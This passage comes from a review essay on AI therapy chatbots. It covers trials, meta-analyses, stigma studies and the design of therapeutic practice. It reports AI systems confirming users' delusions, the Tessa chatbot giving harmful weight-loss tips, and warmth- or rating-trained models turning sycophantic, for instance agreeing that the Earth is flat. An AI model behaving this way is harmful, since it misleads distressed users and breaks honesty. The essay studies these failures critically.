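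GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. The models did worst on delusions, where only about 45% of GPT-4o's replies were appropriate. Five commercial therapy bots responded appropriately about 50% of the time across all the symptoms. One of them, Noni, answered a client who claimed to be dead by acknowledging "difficult feelings after passing away" and asking to hear more. Like an ordinary empathic reply, this reflects the client's feeling and invites them to go on, but it also accepts the delusion that they have died.

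The test is strict about delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) points out that psychiatrists often question a delusion only cautiously, because a patient who feels attacked may stop cooperating. A therapist could therefore have good reasons not to contradict the client in the first reply, but no good therapist would talk as if the client had died.

Moore and colleagues found little sign that larger or newer models did better, apart from an improvement over Llama 2, but later models do better. Aquilina and colleagues ran 16-turn conversations between six models and simulated users who became more and more distressed. In half of the conversations, the user also had a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was a god. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns, Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models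 did so in 53% to 61%. The models weren't told to act as therapists, and such a prompt might change the figures. Still, confirming delusions now looks like a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general.

When the user was delusional, the weaker models recognised distress about as often but were far less likely to recommend help. Prompting them to assess the user's distress before replying didn't solve the problem, but prompting them to look for delusions, with advice on how to respond, made them confirm delusions less often. The failures were associated with accepting more and more of the user's premises over the conversation, not with validating the user's emotions. So a model has to keep track of what it is agreeing with to be safer, but it doesn't have to be colder.

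Moore and colleagues also asked models about fictional people with a mental illness, using questions from a survey of the American public. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%, for instance by declining to work closely with someone who had schizophrenia. Neither gave such answers about a person with everyday troubles. It's unclear what this implies about therapy, because some of the questions, such as whether the person may marry into the family, aren't ones a therapist is asked, and survey answers can predict behaviour poorly.

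*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the survey with eight models, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers, who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, told the models to act as expert therapists and write out their reasoning. They found substantially more stigma in the reasoning than in the answers. One model answered that it would accept a woman with depression joining the family, but it reasoned that depression is treatable, which implies that someone with a lasting illness would be less welcome.

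Some of this reasoning, such as looking for a link between a person's religious behaviour and mental illness, appeared only when the models were told to act as therapists. Sankar and colleagues left these cases out of their main analysis because the role had produced them, but they are useful evidence about role-playing. Looking for symptoms is part of a clinician's job, and a model that copies this habit without a clinician's judgment will find symptoms in healthy people.

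### Why warmth is easier to copy than initiative

Across most of these studies, models do well at the visible signs of the common factors, such as sympathy, validation and a collaborative tone. They do less well at deciding when to change direction, starting something the client hasn't asked for, and fitting a method to the person. One likely reason is that a model can write an empathic sentence without knowing much about the client. "That sounds exhausting" works for a new parent, a carer or a student before exams. But an exercise works only if it addresses this client's problem and the client is ready for it, and it usually takes several turns to complete.

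Starting an exercise is also riskier than asking another question, because a badly chosen exercise can annoy the client at once, while an unnecessary question rarely does obvious harm. If people reward a model for its immediate reply, as Chiu and colleagues suspect, training will favour questions. A human therapist has more reason to try an exercise, with an hour to fill and a supervisor who may ask what the client learned.

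This account fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly, and the evidence has a serious weakness. Almost all of it compares typed conversations with models to spoken sessions in which therapists could see their clients' faces. Baldo and colleagues say this difference may explain some of their results. Their human transcripts also come from a collection published for research and training. Psychologists removed those that didn't illustrate the therapy well, so the models were compared with sessions closer to textbook examples than to ordinary appointments.

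Simulated clients add another distortion. In Baldo and colleagues' model-led sessions, the client had instructions to send at least 40 short messages, cover four or more topics and bring up something new whenever the conversation slowed down. Such a client keeps answering even if the therapist only asks questions, whereas a real client might fall silent, get bored or ask for something other than questions.

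The objection applies less to the finding about fit, because Herbener and colleagues' clients were real people who typed to the chatbot, and it still struggled to adapt its methods to them. *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports another study in which the human therapist also worked by text and still scored consistently better than ChatGPT, though the study used only one therapist, a psychiatrist with experience in CBT. The finding that models rarely start an exercise is less secure, because it rests on simulated clients. Researchers could test it properly by having therapists and models treat similar clients through the same chat window, with the same instructions about how much to write.

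## Do patients improve, and does the therapeutic design account for it?

Researchers have to measure symptoms, preferably in a randomised trial, to find out whether people feel better a month after talking to a chatbot, because a transcript can't show this. Several randomised trials of chatbots built on language models have appeared since 2025, and in many of them users improved more than people who got no treatment. It is much less clear whether the therapy that developers built into the chatbots caused the improvement.

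### What the control group gets

The control group in many chatbot trials is made up of people on a waiting list, who get nothing until the study ends. Both groups have the same time to recover on their own, so comparing them removes that part of the improvement. The rest is credited to the chatbot, whether it comes from the exercises, the sympathetic replies, the daily reminders, the habit of putting worries into words or the hope that a new treatment will work. Waiting may also slow recovery, because someone who expects help in four weeks has less reason to look for it elsewhere. That would make the chatbot look better than it is.

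Trials with other control groups answer narrower questions. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a randomised trial of an app whose chatbot guides people through CBT exercises. The control group got a digital workbook, so the trial tests roughly what the app adds to written material. If the control group instead talks to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, both groups get conversation, attention and sympathy, and the difference in their outcomes shows what the therapeutic design adds. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore analyse the two kinds of comparison separately in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*.

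A trial that uses ChatGPT as the control resembles a dismantling study and shares one of its weaknesses, which is that the control group may also receive the technique being tested. General models train on text that includes plenty of CBT advice, so ChatGPT may offer some of it to a user who describes a problem, even though nobody designed the conversation as therapy. A technique that helps could then seem to add nothing.

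### Therabot against a waiting list

The best-known trial with a waiting list tested Therabot, a chatbot built by fine-tuning a language model on mental health dialogues curated by experts. It is based on newer forms of CBT, which put more weight on accepting difficult thoughts than on disputing them. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with clinically significant depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to the waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

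After four weeks, depression scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22. Therabot's advantage was about 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. But more than half of its users' improvement by week eight would probably have happened anyway, since people on the waiting list improved by that much too.

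The effects on the other two problems were large. At four weeks, the difference between the groups was 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.84 puts the average user ahead of about 80% of the waiting list. The intervals were wide (0.38 to 1.30 for anxiety and 0.26 to 1.37 for weight concerns), but both excluded zero. At eight weeks, the effects were 0.79 for anxiety and 0.63 for weight concerns.

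The Therabot trial is good evidence that people with serious symptoms can improve while using a chatbot. Only seven people dropped out, and users sent an average of 260 messages. However, participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so hope or disappointment could have affected their answers. About 27% were also receiving other treatment. Staff also supervised Therabot, checking its replies after it sent them and contacting users 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

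Heinz and colleagues suggest that Therabot succeeded because it drew on proven therapies, was available at any hour, and could hold an open-ended, personal conversation. The trial compared users who got all three with a waiting list that got none, so it can't separate their effects. ChatGPT also offers conversation at any hour, and two trials in 2026 used it as a control.

### Two trials against ChatGPT

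Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, in which the therapist asks what the client wants to be different and looks for a small step towards it. For three weeks, one group was supposed to have three ChatMind sessions a week. A second was told to talk to ChatGPT equally often about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. A third only filled in questionnaires and got access to ChatMind afterwards.

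Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial in Mandarin, reported in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*. They assigned people to a waiting list, an educational e-book, ChatGPT or Nancy, a chatbot built on a language model specialised in counselling. For each pair of groups, the table shows how many more points depression scores fell in the first group than in the second, with effect sizes in brackets.

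| | Kuta and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | 501 adults with at least mild depression or anxiety |
| Length | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Therapy chatbot against no treatment | 2.67 points (0.47) | 2.95 points (0.61) |
| ChatGPT against no treatment | 2.47 points (0.44) | about 0.8 points |
| Therapy chatbot against ChatGPT | 0.19 points (0.03) | 2.13 points (0.44) |

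Nancy's users improved by 2.95 points more than people on the waiting list and 2.13 points more than ChatGPT's users, so ChatGPT's users improved by about 0.8 points more than people on the waiting list.

At first sight the trials disagree about whether therapeutic design matters. But Kuta and colleagues had only 44 people in the ChatMind group and 60 in the ChatGPT group. For small effects, the uncertainty of an effect size is roughly:

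1.96 × √(1 ÷ 44 + 1 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.39

The interval they report is slightly wider than this, from 0.39 in ChatGPT's favour to 0.46 in ChatMind's. The advantage of 0.44 that Zhu and colleagues found falls just inside it. Zhu and colleagues' estimate is also uncertain, with an interval of about 0.12 to 0.76. A true advantage of 0.2 or 0.3 for a therapy chatbot would fit both trials.

The average of the two results, weighted toward the more precise one, is an advantage of about 0.29, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.55. This assumes that both trials estimate the same effect, though they tested different products on different people. Allowing the true effect to differ between trials widens the interval enough to include zero. Both trials were far too small to detect an advantage of 0.2 reliably.

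The two therapy chatbots did about equally well compared with no treatment. The trials differ mainly in how well ChatGPT did, which could be chance. Or ChatGPT may help more when people use it as Kuta and colleagues asked them to, for at least ten minutes three times a week, on a problem that is bothering them. Setting aside time for a session may be part of what makes it useful.

Both trials have weaknesses that limit what we can conclude. Kuta and colleagues planned theirs to detect an enormous effect of 1.24. Both chatbots reduced PHQ-9 scores, but neither made a significant difference to anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. ChatMind's advantage over no treatment on the PHQ-9 was barely significant after correction for testing several outcomes, and that was with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. It would not have been significant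 with the more usual two-sided test. The paper gives inconsistent dropout figures, ranging from 37% to 52%.

The researchers also recruited some participants through a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company. People who already liked that company's products might favour ChatMind, so this is unlikely to explain why it failed to beat ChatGPT. Only 39% of ChatMind users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. That might be a better explanation, but even among people who had followed the instructions, ChatGPT did very slightly better on depression.

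In the other trial, Nancy's users improved by 5.81 points more on depression than people who got the e-book but only 2.95 more than people on the waiting list, so the e-book group must have done nearly 3 points worse than people who got nothing. They also did about 1.5 points worse on anxiety. The difference in depression is too large to put down to chance, and it's hard to see why reading about mental health for four weeks would make people that much more depressed.

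Disappointment is one possible explanation. People who sign up for a trial of a new chatbot and get a book may feel let down and rate their month more harshly, whereas people on a waiting list can still look forward to something. This is only a guess, but if disappointment can move scores by 3 points, it could also produce the main result, a 2-point gap between people who got a special counselling chatbot and people who got ChatGPT, which they could have used anyway.

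Nancy's advantage can't be due to seeming warmer, because users in Zhu and colleagues' study rated the two chatbots almost equally empathetic, at 35.49 for Nancy and 34.92 for ChatGPT. Nancy's users talked only slightly more, with a median of 17.2 turns per day of use against 16.4. The researchers think that designing a model for therapy may add clinical value beyond general conversation. They may be right, but Nancy and ChatGPT are separate products that differ in their underlying models as well as in their therapeutic design.

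### One model with and without a therapy layer

A cleaner experiment would use the same language model in both groups and add the therapeutic design to only one. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. They used the Limbic Layer, software that adds clinical reasoning to a general model. Limbic, the company that makes the layer, describes the study as the first to show that AI can "reach and exceed the highest levels of therapeutic performance." The study's two parts support very different conclusions.

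In the randomised part, 227 people each had a live, unscripted session with a general model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), one of those models with the Limbic Layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Then 22 clinicians scored transcripts on a standard scale of CBT competence, without knowing who or what had conducted the session.

The company reports that models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than models without it, and that clinicians preferred them 83% of the time on core criteria such as structure and avoiding harm. The layer helped all four models equally. Models with the layer also outscored the human therapists on every aspect of competence the clinicians assessed, including empathy and guided discovery. On another clinician rating, 74.3% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top tenth of human sessions. The people who had the sessions rated the AI about the same as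 the human therapists.

Because the models were the same and the layer was assigned at random, the layer probably caused the higher scores. This is strong evidence that therapeutic design can change how competently a model appears to conduct a session. It also suggests that developers can fix the difficulty models have with CBT-specific skills. But a single rated session did not determine whether anyone's symptoms improved, and earlier research on human therapists found that competence scores barely predict recovery.

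The second part does measure recovery, but without randomising participants. It analyses 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users of Limbic's app. Some users were members of the public in North America, and others were patients of NHS Talking Therapies, England's public therapy service, who were also seeing a human therapist. The app uses the layer a lot in structured therapy sessions and very little in open conversation, so some users had much more exposure to it than others. Over about ten weeks, 52% of the users with the most exposure recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

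Even given the randomised result, the layer may not explain the extra 19 percentage points, because users largely determined their own exposure to it. Someone who works through structured sessions gets more of the layer than someone who drops in to chat, and the people who do the exercises may be those who would have recovered anyway.

Differences in motivation alone could produce a large gap in recovery rates. Suppose 60% of motivated users and 25% of the rest recover, whatever the app does. If motivated users make up 77% of the high-exposure group and 23% of the other group, the recovery rates will be 52% and 33%, even though the layer has no effect. Real differences in motivation are probably smaller, but users may also differ in how ill they are, how much free time they have and, among the NHS patients, how much help they get from their therapist. Differences in illness could make the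 layer look less effective than it is, if the people who need it most are also the least likely to recover.

The size of the gap also depends on where the researchers drew the line between high and lower exposure, and Limbic has a commercial interest in a large gap. Rollwage (2025) lists a company email address for the study's first author, Max Rollwage. None of this means that the figures are wrong. The blinded ratings in particular are hard to bias, provided the transcripts gave no clue to who had written them. But the company could test the more important question, whether the layer improves patients' symptoms, by randomly switching it on for some users and off for others, then comparing their symptoms ten weeks later.

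### What the pooled trials found

There are several meta-analyses of the chatbot trials. One, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in late 2026, covers 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots, which compose each reply with a language model or similar system. Yesil (2026) reports in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.41. A more cautious method widened the interval to include zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant.

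The reviewers rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few trials followed people for more than three months or reported much about safety. The average effect of 0.21 is also much smaller than the effects in the Therabot trial, so Therabot may not be typical. Some chatbots may not help at all. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports on one that made no difference to people who were pregnant or had recently given birth.

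Reviews that include older chatbots report similar or slightly larger average effects. Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, found effects of 0.31 on depression and 0.28 on anxiety. The effect on depression was larger in people who already had symptoms. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials and found a small effect on depression but no significant effect on anxiety.

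Effects vary so widely around these averages that the averages are little help in choosing a chatbot for a clinic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, found an average effect of 0.30 in 14 trials of generative chatbots. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a similar chatbot in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.85 to 1.67, or from serious harm to a very large benefit. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports a prediction interval from a harm of 0.58 to a benefit of 1.50.

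The reviews allow a rough test of whether sounding more like a therapist helps. Of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues collected, 31 used older chatbots that choose from replies written in advance by their developers. These chatbots are much worse than language models at imitating a therapist's conversation. If natural conversation were a major reason chatbots help, generative chatbots should have a clear advantage, but their average effects of 0.21 and 0.30 are no larger than the 0.31 in this mostly older group.

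*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* compared the types directly in trials with adolescents and young adults. Chatbots with ready-made replies had the strongest and most reliable effect on depression. Generative chatbots may have had a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues cite another meta-analysis in which generative chatbots did better. None of these comparisons is randomised, and the trials differ in their participants, control groups and therapy. A scripted chatbot may also make up for its stilted conversation by taking every user through a complete exercise, which language models acting as therapists seldom start on their own.

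Only a few trials compare one chatbot with another. Shao and colleagues found two that they could combine, both among university students. In both, the control group talked to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a therapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. ELIZA has no model of the user's problem, so it copies little more than the surface of therapy. The other group talked to MYLO, a scripted program designed to help people solve problems.

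MYLO did slightly worse than ELIZA, by 0.17 standard deviations on depression and 0.19 on anxiety. But with only two trials, the interval for depression runs from an advantage of 0.58 for MYLO to an advantage of 0.91 for ELIZA, so either could be much better than the other. By contrast, chatbots beat waiting lists and other low-intensity controls by 0.41 on depression, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.56. Researchers therefore know fairly well that students who talk to a chatbot do better than students who wait, but very little about which chatbot helps most.

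Most meta-analyses can't help with that question because of the trials they include. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, left out any trial in which the control group also had a chatbot. They found that chatbots meant mainly for company and emotional support had larger effects than those meant for tasks such as exercises. That fits the idea that common factors account for much of the benefit, but it again compares different trials. A lonely person may gain more from company than a student with exam nerves gains from a breathing exercise, whichever chatbot provides it.

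### Warmth from a machine

If a chatbot helps mainly through common factors, it matters whether people respond to a machine's sympathy as they do to a person's. In Wampold's contextual model, part of the benefit comes from contact with someone who is honest and cares. A chatbot's user knows there is no such person, but the chatbot can still help through the model's other two routes, hope and useful tasks.

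People seem to form something like an alliance with chatbots. Therabot's users rated theirs about as highly as patients in outpatient therapy do. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) studied 527 users of the chatbot Clare, who also reported a working alliance early on. But alliance scores partly reflect agreement on goals and tasks, which is possible with software, and they don't show that the alliance helps users recover.

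A high score also doesn't distinguish therapy chatbots from other chatbots. In the late-2026 meta-analysis that Yesil describes, generative chatbots had no advantage in alliance over other conversational programs. Similarly, Nancy had almost no advantage over ChatGPT in empathy.

Researchers can separate the effect of a helper's words from the effect of people's beliefs about the helper by changing who writes while keeping the belief the same. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026) did this with 90 young adults in China. One group had CBT sessions with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time of the 2024 trial. Another had sessions with psychology and psychiatry students who had trained in CBT for three months, and a third got no treatment. The researchers told everyone in the first two groups that their therapist was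 an AI, and nobody who talked to a student volunteered any suspicion that the therapist was human.

Over four weeks and eight hours of typed conversation, anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21 fell by 3.57 points among the students' clients and 1.94 among the chatbot's users. Neither result was significantly better than no treatment in the main analysis. With 30 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only an effect size of about 0.7 or more, so it could have missed a real benefit from either. When the researchers left out the three people who dropped out, the students' clients did significantly better than the untreated group.

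The clearest difference was in how much people thought they had benefited. On a scale from 15 to 75, the students' clients averaged 63.7 and the chatbot's users 54.0, a gap of almost one standard deviation. Both groups believed they were talking to a machine, so the difference must have come from the messages themselves rather than from belief in a human therapist. In interviews, the chatbot's users described it as formulaic and bad at recognising subtle emotions, whereas the students' clients said they felt understood and that the conversation helped them reflect more deeply.

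The three groups' anxiety scores at the end did not differ significantly, so the researchers go a little too far when they call the chatbot less effective and say its limitations probably explain why. A newer model might also close the gap, since users in the Limbic study rated models with the layer about as highly as licensed therapists. The comparison is further complicated because the students had practised writing like an AI to keep up the pretence, and some of their clients found their replies mechanical too.

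The opposite experiment keeps the words the same and changes the label. Dolan's report suggests that labels matter for empathy, since people rated AI therapy more highly until they learned that a machine had written it. If clients feel the same way, a chatbot's warmth will help them less than identical words from a person.

But believing that the listener is a machine can also help. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged, and more willing to disclose things and express sadness, than people who thought a human was operating it. Someone too ashamed to tell a therapist about a binge or a compulsion might tell a chatbot, and could then get help with it. The label could therefore weaken one part of therapy and strengthen another, and the balance may differ from person to person.

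Empathy ratings and willingness to disclose don't measure recovery. To measure the effect of the label on recovery, researchers would have to give people the same replies for several weeks, tell half of them that a person had written the replies, and compare their symptoms afterwards. That would mean deceiving distressed people about whether anyone was listening. The Chinese trial deceived people in the other direction and explained the deception at the end, but its participants may still have told a fellow student things that they would only have told a machine.

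## How can a practice be specified when nobody knows which parts matter?

The developers of Therabot, Nancy and the Limbic Layer each had to tell a language model what good therapy is, although decades of trials haven't settled which parts of therapy help. Developers can't easily wait for better trials, because people already talk to chatbots about their troubles. A developer can convey a practice by procedure, demonstration, ratings, outcomes or reasons. The table applies each method to one small part of CBT, the diary in which clients write down their thoughts.

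| Method | What the developer gives the system |
|---|---|
| Procedure | An instruction to review the diary at the start of every session |
| Demonstration | Transcripts of expert therapists reviewing diaries |
| Ratings | A score from a client or clinician for each conversation about the diary |
| Outcomes | The change in the client's symptoms over the next two months |
| Reasons | An explanation of what the diary is for, so that the system can tell when something else would work better |

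Most real systems mix several of these, but they go wrong in different ways.

### Procedures

Manuals and checklists are good for preventing omissions. The student who spun a patient round in a chair had skipped the explanation and hadn't got the patient's agreement, and a checklist that included both steps would probably have prevented the mistake.

Language models leave things out too. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a model to conduct a psychiatric patient's first interview. Training reduced the share of simulated interviews in which the model missed at least one critical question from 96.9% to 60.6%. The researchers point out that a filter on the model's output can stop a dangerous prescription but can't catch a question the model never asks. They recommend a checklist outside the model that keeps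 the interview open until the model has covered the mandatory topics.

In *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy*, Anvari and Wehbe describe Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders that originally followed fixed rules. After its makers added generative AI, it began to give users harmful weight-loss tips. Anvari and Wehbe want chatbots to look up relevant passages in clinical manuals before they reply. But two of the three sources they suggest, the DSM-5 and the ICD-11, are catalogues of diagnoses with little guidance on how to conduct a session. The third, CBT protocols, would be more useful. Even so, a model can fail to apply the right guidance when it has it, as GPT-4o did when Moore and colleagues put clinical guidelines in its prompt.

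The harder problem is knowing when to depart from the procedure. Therapists who follow their manuals more closely hardly get better results, and one plausible reason is that good therapists sometimes put the manual aside. A developer can write exceptions into the rules, but somebody still has to judge whether an exception applies. Sensible rules can also conflict, as "follow up on homework" and "let the client choose the topic" do when a client who skipped the homework wants to talk about something else. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 requests that set one principle in AI companies' behavioural guidelines against another. They found thousands of cases in which the guidelines contradicted themselves or were ambiguous.

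Some situations still call for a fixed rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, says that rules make most sense when mistakes would be very harmful, when individual judgment may be unreliable, or when people would exploit a lack of firm commitments. Asking about immediate danger when a client mentions suicide meets the first two conditions. The question will sometimes be unnecessary, but asking it needlessly does little harm compared with failing to ask a client who is in danger. Setting an agenda at the start of every session meets none of the three conditions.

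### Demonstrations

A system that copies whole sessions of expert therapy doesn't need anyone to know which parts matter, because it copies the parts that work along with everything else. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the strongest case for this kind of copying in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), using the example of bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide.

The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash cassava roots, then separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. By Henrich's account, this takes about a quarter of a woman's day. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate stomach trouble, so a cook who tried it as a shortcut would conclude that most of the work was pointless. But enough cyanide would remain to poison her family slowly, and the damage might not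 show for years. Portuguese traders later took cassava to West Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

Children seem to copy this way without anyone telling them to. In 2005, Horner and Whiten showed young chimpanzees and small children how to get a reward out of a box with a series of actions, some of them useless. When the box was transparent, so that the useless actions visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them but the children kept copying them. Lyons, Young and Keil found in 2007 that children did this even after the researchers told them to leave out anything silly or unnecessary. Psychologists call this over-imitation. It would protect a child learning to prepare cassava, but the experiments don't show that children are guarding against hidden causes, since they may also copy just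 to fit in.

In *On cargo culting and hacking*, ezyang argues that someone who doesn't know how an experiment works should preserve as many of its superficial features as possible, in case one of them matters. A reader replied that scientists who mindlessly copy everything may credit an effect to the wrong factor, and that if enough papers repeat the claim, nobody can tell it from an established fact.

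How far the cassava argument extends to therapy depends on how the practice developed. Families prepared cassava for many generations, and those who skipped important steps presumably fared worse. Psychotherapy is much younger, and therapists often don't learn how their clients are doing a year later. Copying everything is also a bigger problem in therapy. An unnecessary step in preparing cassava wastes an afternoon, but Pompoli and colleagues suspect that muscle relaxation takes up time that patients with panic disorder could have spent on something more helpful.

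A learner can also pick up a habit that isn't obvious in any single example. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach a model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but nearly all showed the model asking, so it learned to ask about everything, even "What is 1+1?" The researchers explain that if the data mostly has the form "if X then Y", a model can fit it by always doing Y. Similarly, a collection of transcripts chosen to show therapists challenging beliefs could teach a learner to challenge every belief.

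The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raises a more basic problem in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds, but the pile collapses 5% of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock over the pile exactly as the person does. The person sometimes knocks over the pile but never stacks the blocks that slowly, so by several natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, even though the person would rather have the blocks stacked slowly.

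When a client starts to cry, a therapist will usually respond to the tears, but will occasionally miss them and say something generic. A text-only chatbot can't see tears, but it can imitate the generic remark perfectly. It would do better to ask how the client is feeling while typing, which a therapist who can see the client doesn't need to ask.

Christiano acknowledges that copying is attractive because a perfect copy would never do anything its user wouldn't do, which would rule out many disasters. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute several arguments that systems that imitate humans could cause human extinction, though a system that poses no such risk can still be a useless therapist. Since no realistic system can copy a person exactly, Christiano thinks the sensible fallback is to have the system maximise something, such as good results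 or a rater's score.

### Ratings and other proxies

A rater can often recognise good work without being able to say what makes it good. Ratings are also fast, and a developer can collect thousands of them. But they are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose a client wrongly believes that all her colleagues despise her. The scores in this example are invented and run from 0 to 10.

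| Reply | Client's rating | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Brushes her off | 2 | 1 |
| Sympathises, then asks what makes her think so | 7 | 8 |
| Sympathises and agrees that they despise her | 9 | 2 |

If human therapists rarely agree with clients who are wrong, the sessions that get high ratings will tend to be the ones that help, and the rating will look like an excellent proxy for benefit. A system trained to get the highest rating will learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's personality in 2025 because of it.

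Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style alone makes models less accurate and more sycophantic in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. According to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as if the user's closest and most supportive friend had written it, without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked them questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

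Warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the researchers' illustration, a user who is feeling down thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that it's a sphere, while the warm one replies with sympathy and agrees that it's flat.

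Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the condition, these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Prompting models to be warm also made them less accurate, but less consistently than training did.

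Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They fine-tuned three models of about eight billion parameters on conversations from the same source, once with the replies rewritten to sound warm and once with the original replies. On the three question sets that test general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, accuracy fell by an average of about 6 points in both cases. Training on those conversations lowered accuracy even without added warmth, probably because they differed so much from the test questions.

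Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger models, and they also found signs that small models lose more ability during fine-tuning. The newer study does little to undermine the finding about sycophancy, because the original models in its test resisted agreeing with the user only about 4% to 6% of the time, so warmth could hardly make them worse.

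Shi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini answered 73.2% of trivia questions correctly with a plain prompt but only 62.0% when told to be warm all the time. The loss disappeared when the prompt asked for warmth in response to emotional content and directness about facts. This fits the idea that the form of a practice helps only at the right moment.

The fine-tuned models in these two studies learned warmth by imitating rewritten replies, not by earning high ratings. Shi and colleagues came closer to testing Goodhart's law by training one small model with rewards mainly for empathy. Its replies became more empathetic, but it recalled fewer facts and became less honest. This was a single preliminary run, so it's only weak evidence that rewarding empathy causes these losses.

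Removing visible signs of sympathy may not stop a model from confirming users' delusions. Google DeepMind trained a new model after filtering out training examples that opened by validating the user's emotions. The new model opened that way in 20% of replies, compared with 26% for the model trained on all the examples, but it confirmed delusions about as often. Such a small change in style makes this a weak test, though the result is consistent with the earlier finding by Aquilina and colleagues that the danger comes from accepting a user's premises.

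### Outcomes

Instead of rating sessions, one could measure whether clients get better. A system could then keep whatever works without anyone needing to know which parts of therapy matter. Training on results has worked well for maths and coding, but a client's recovery may take months and also depends on events outside therapy, such as a new job or a bad winter.

A large company could still compare two versions of a chatbot this way. By the formula given earlier, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,568 users per version, which isn't many for a popular product. But the comparison would show only which version works better, not which of several hundred replies helped a particular user.

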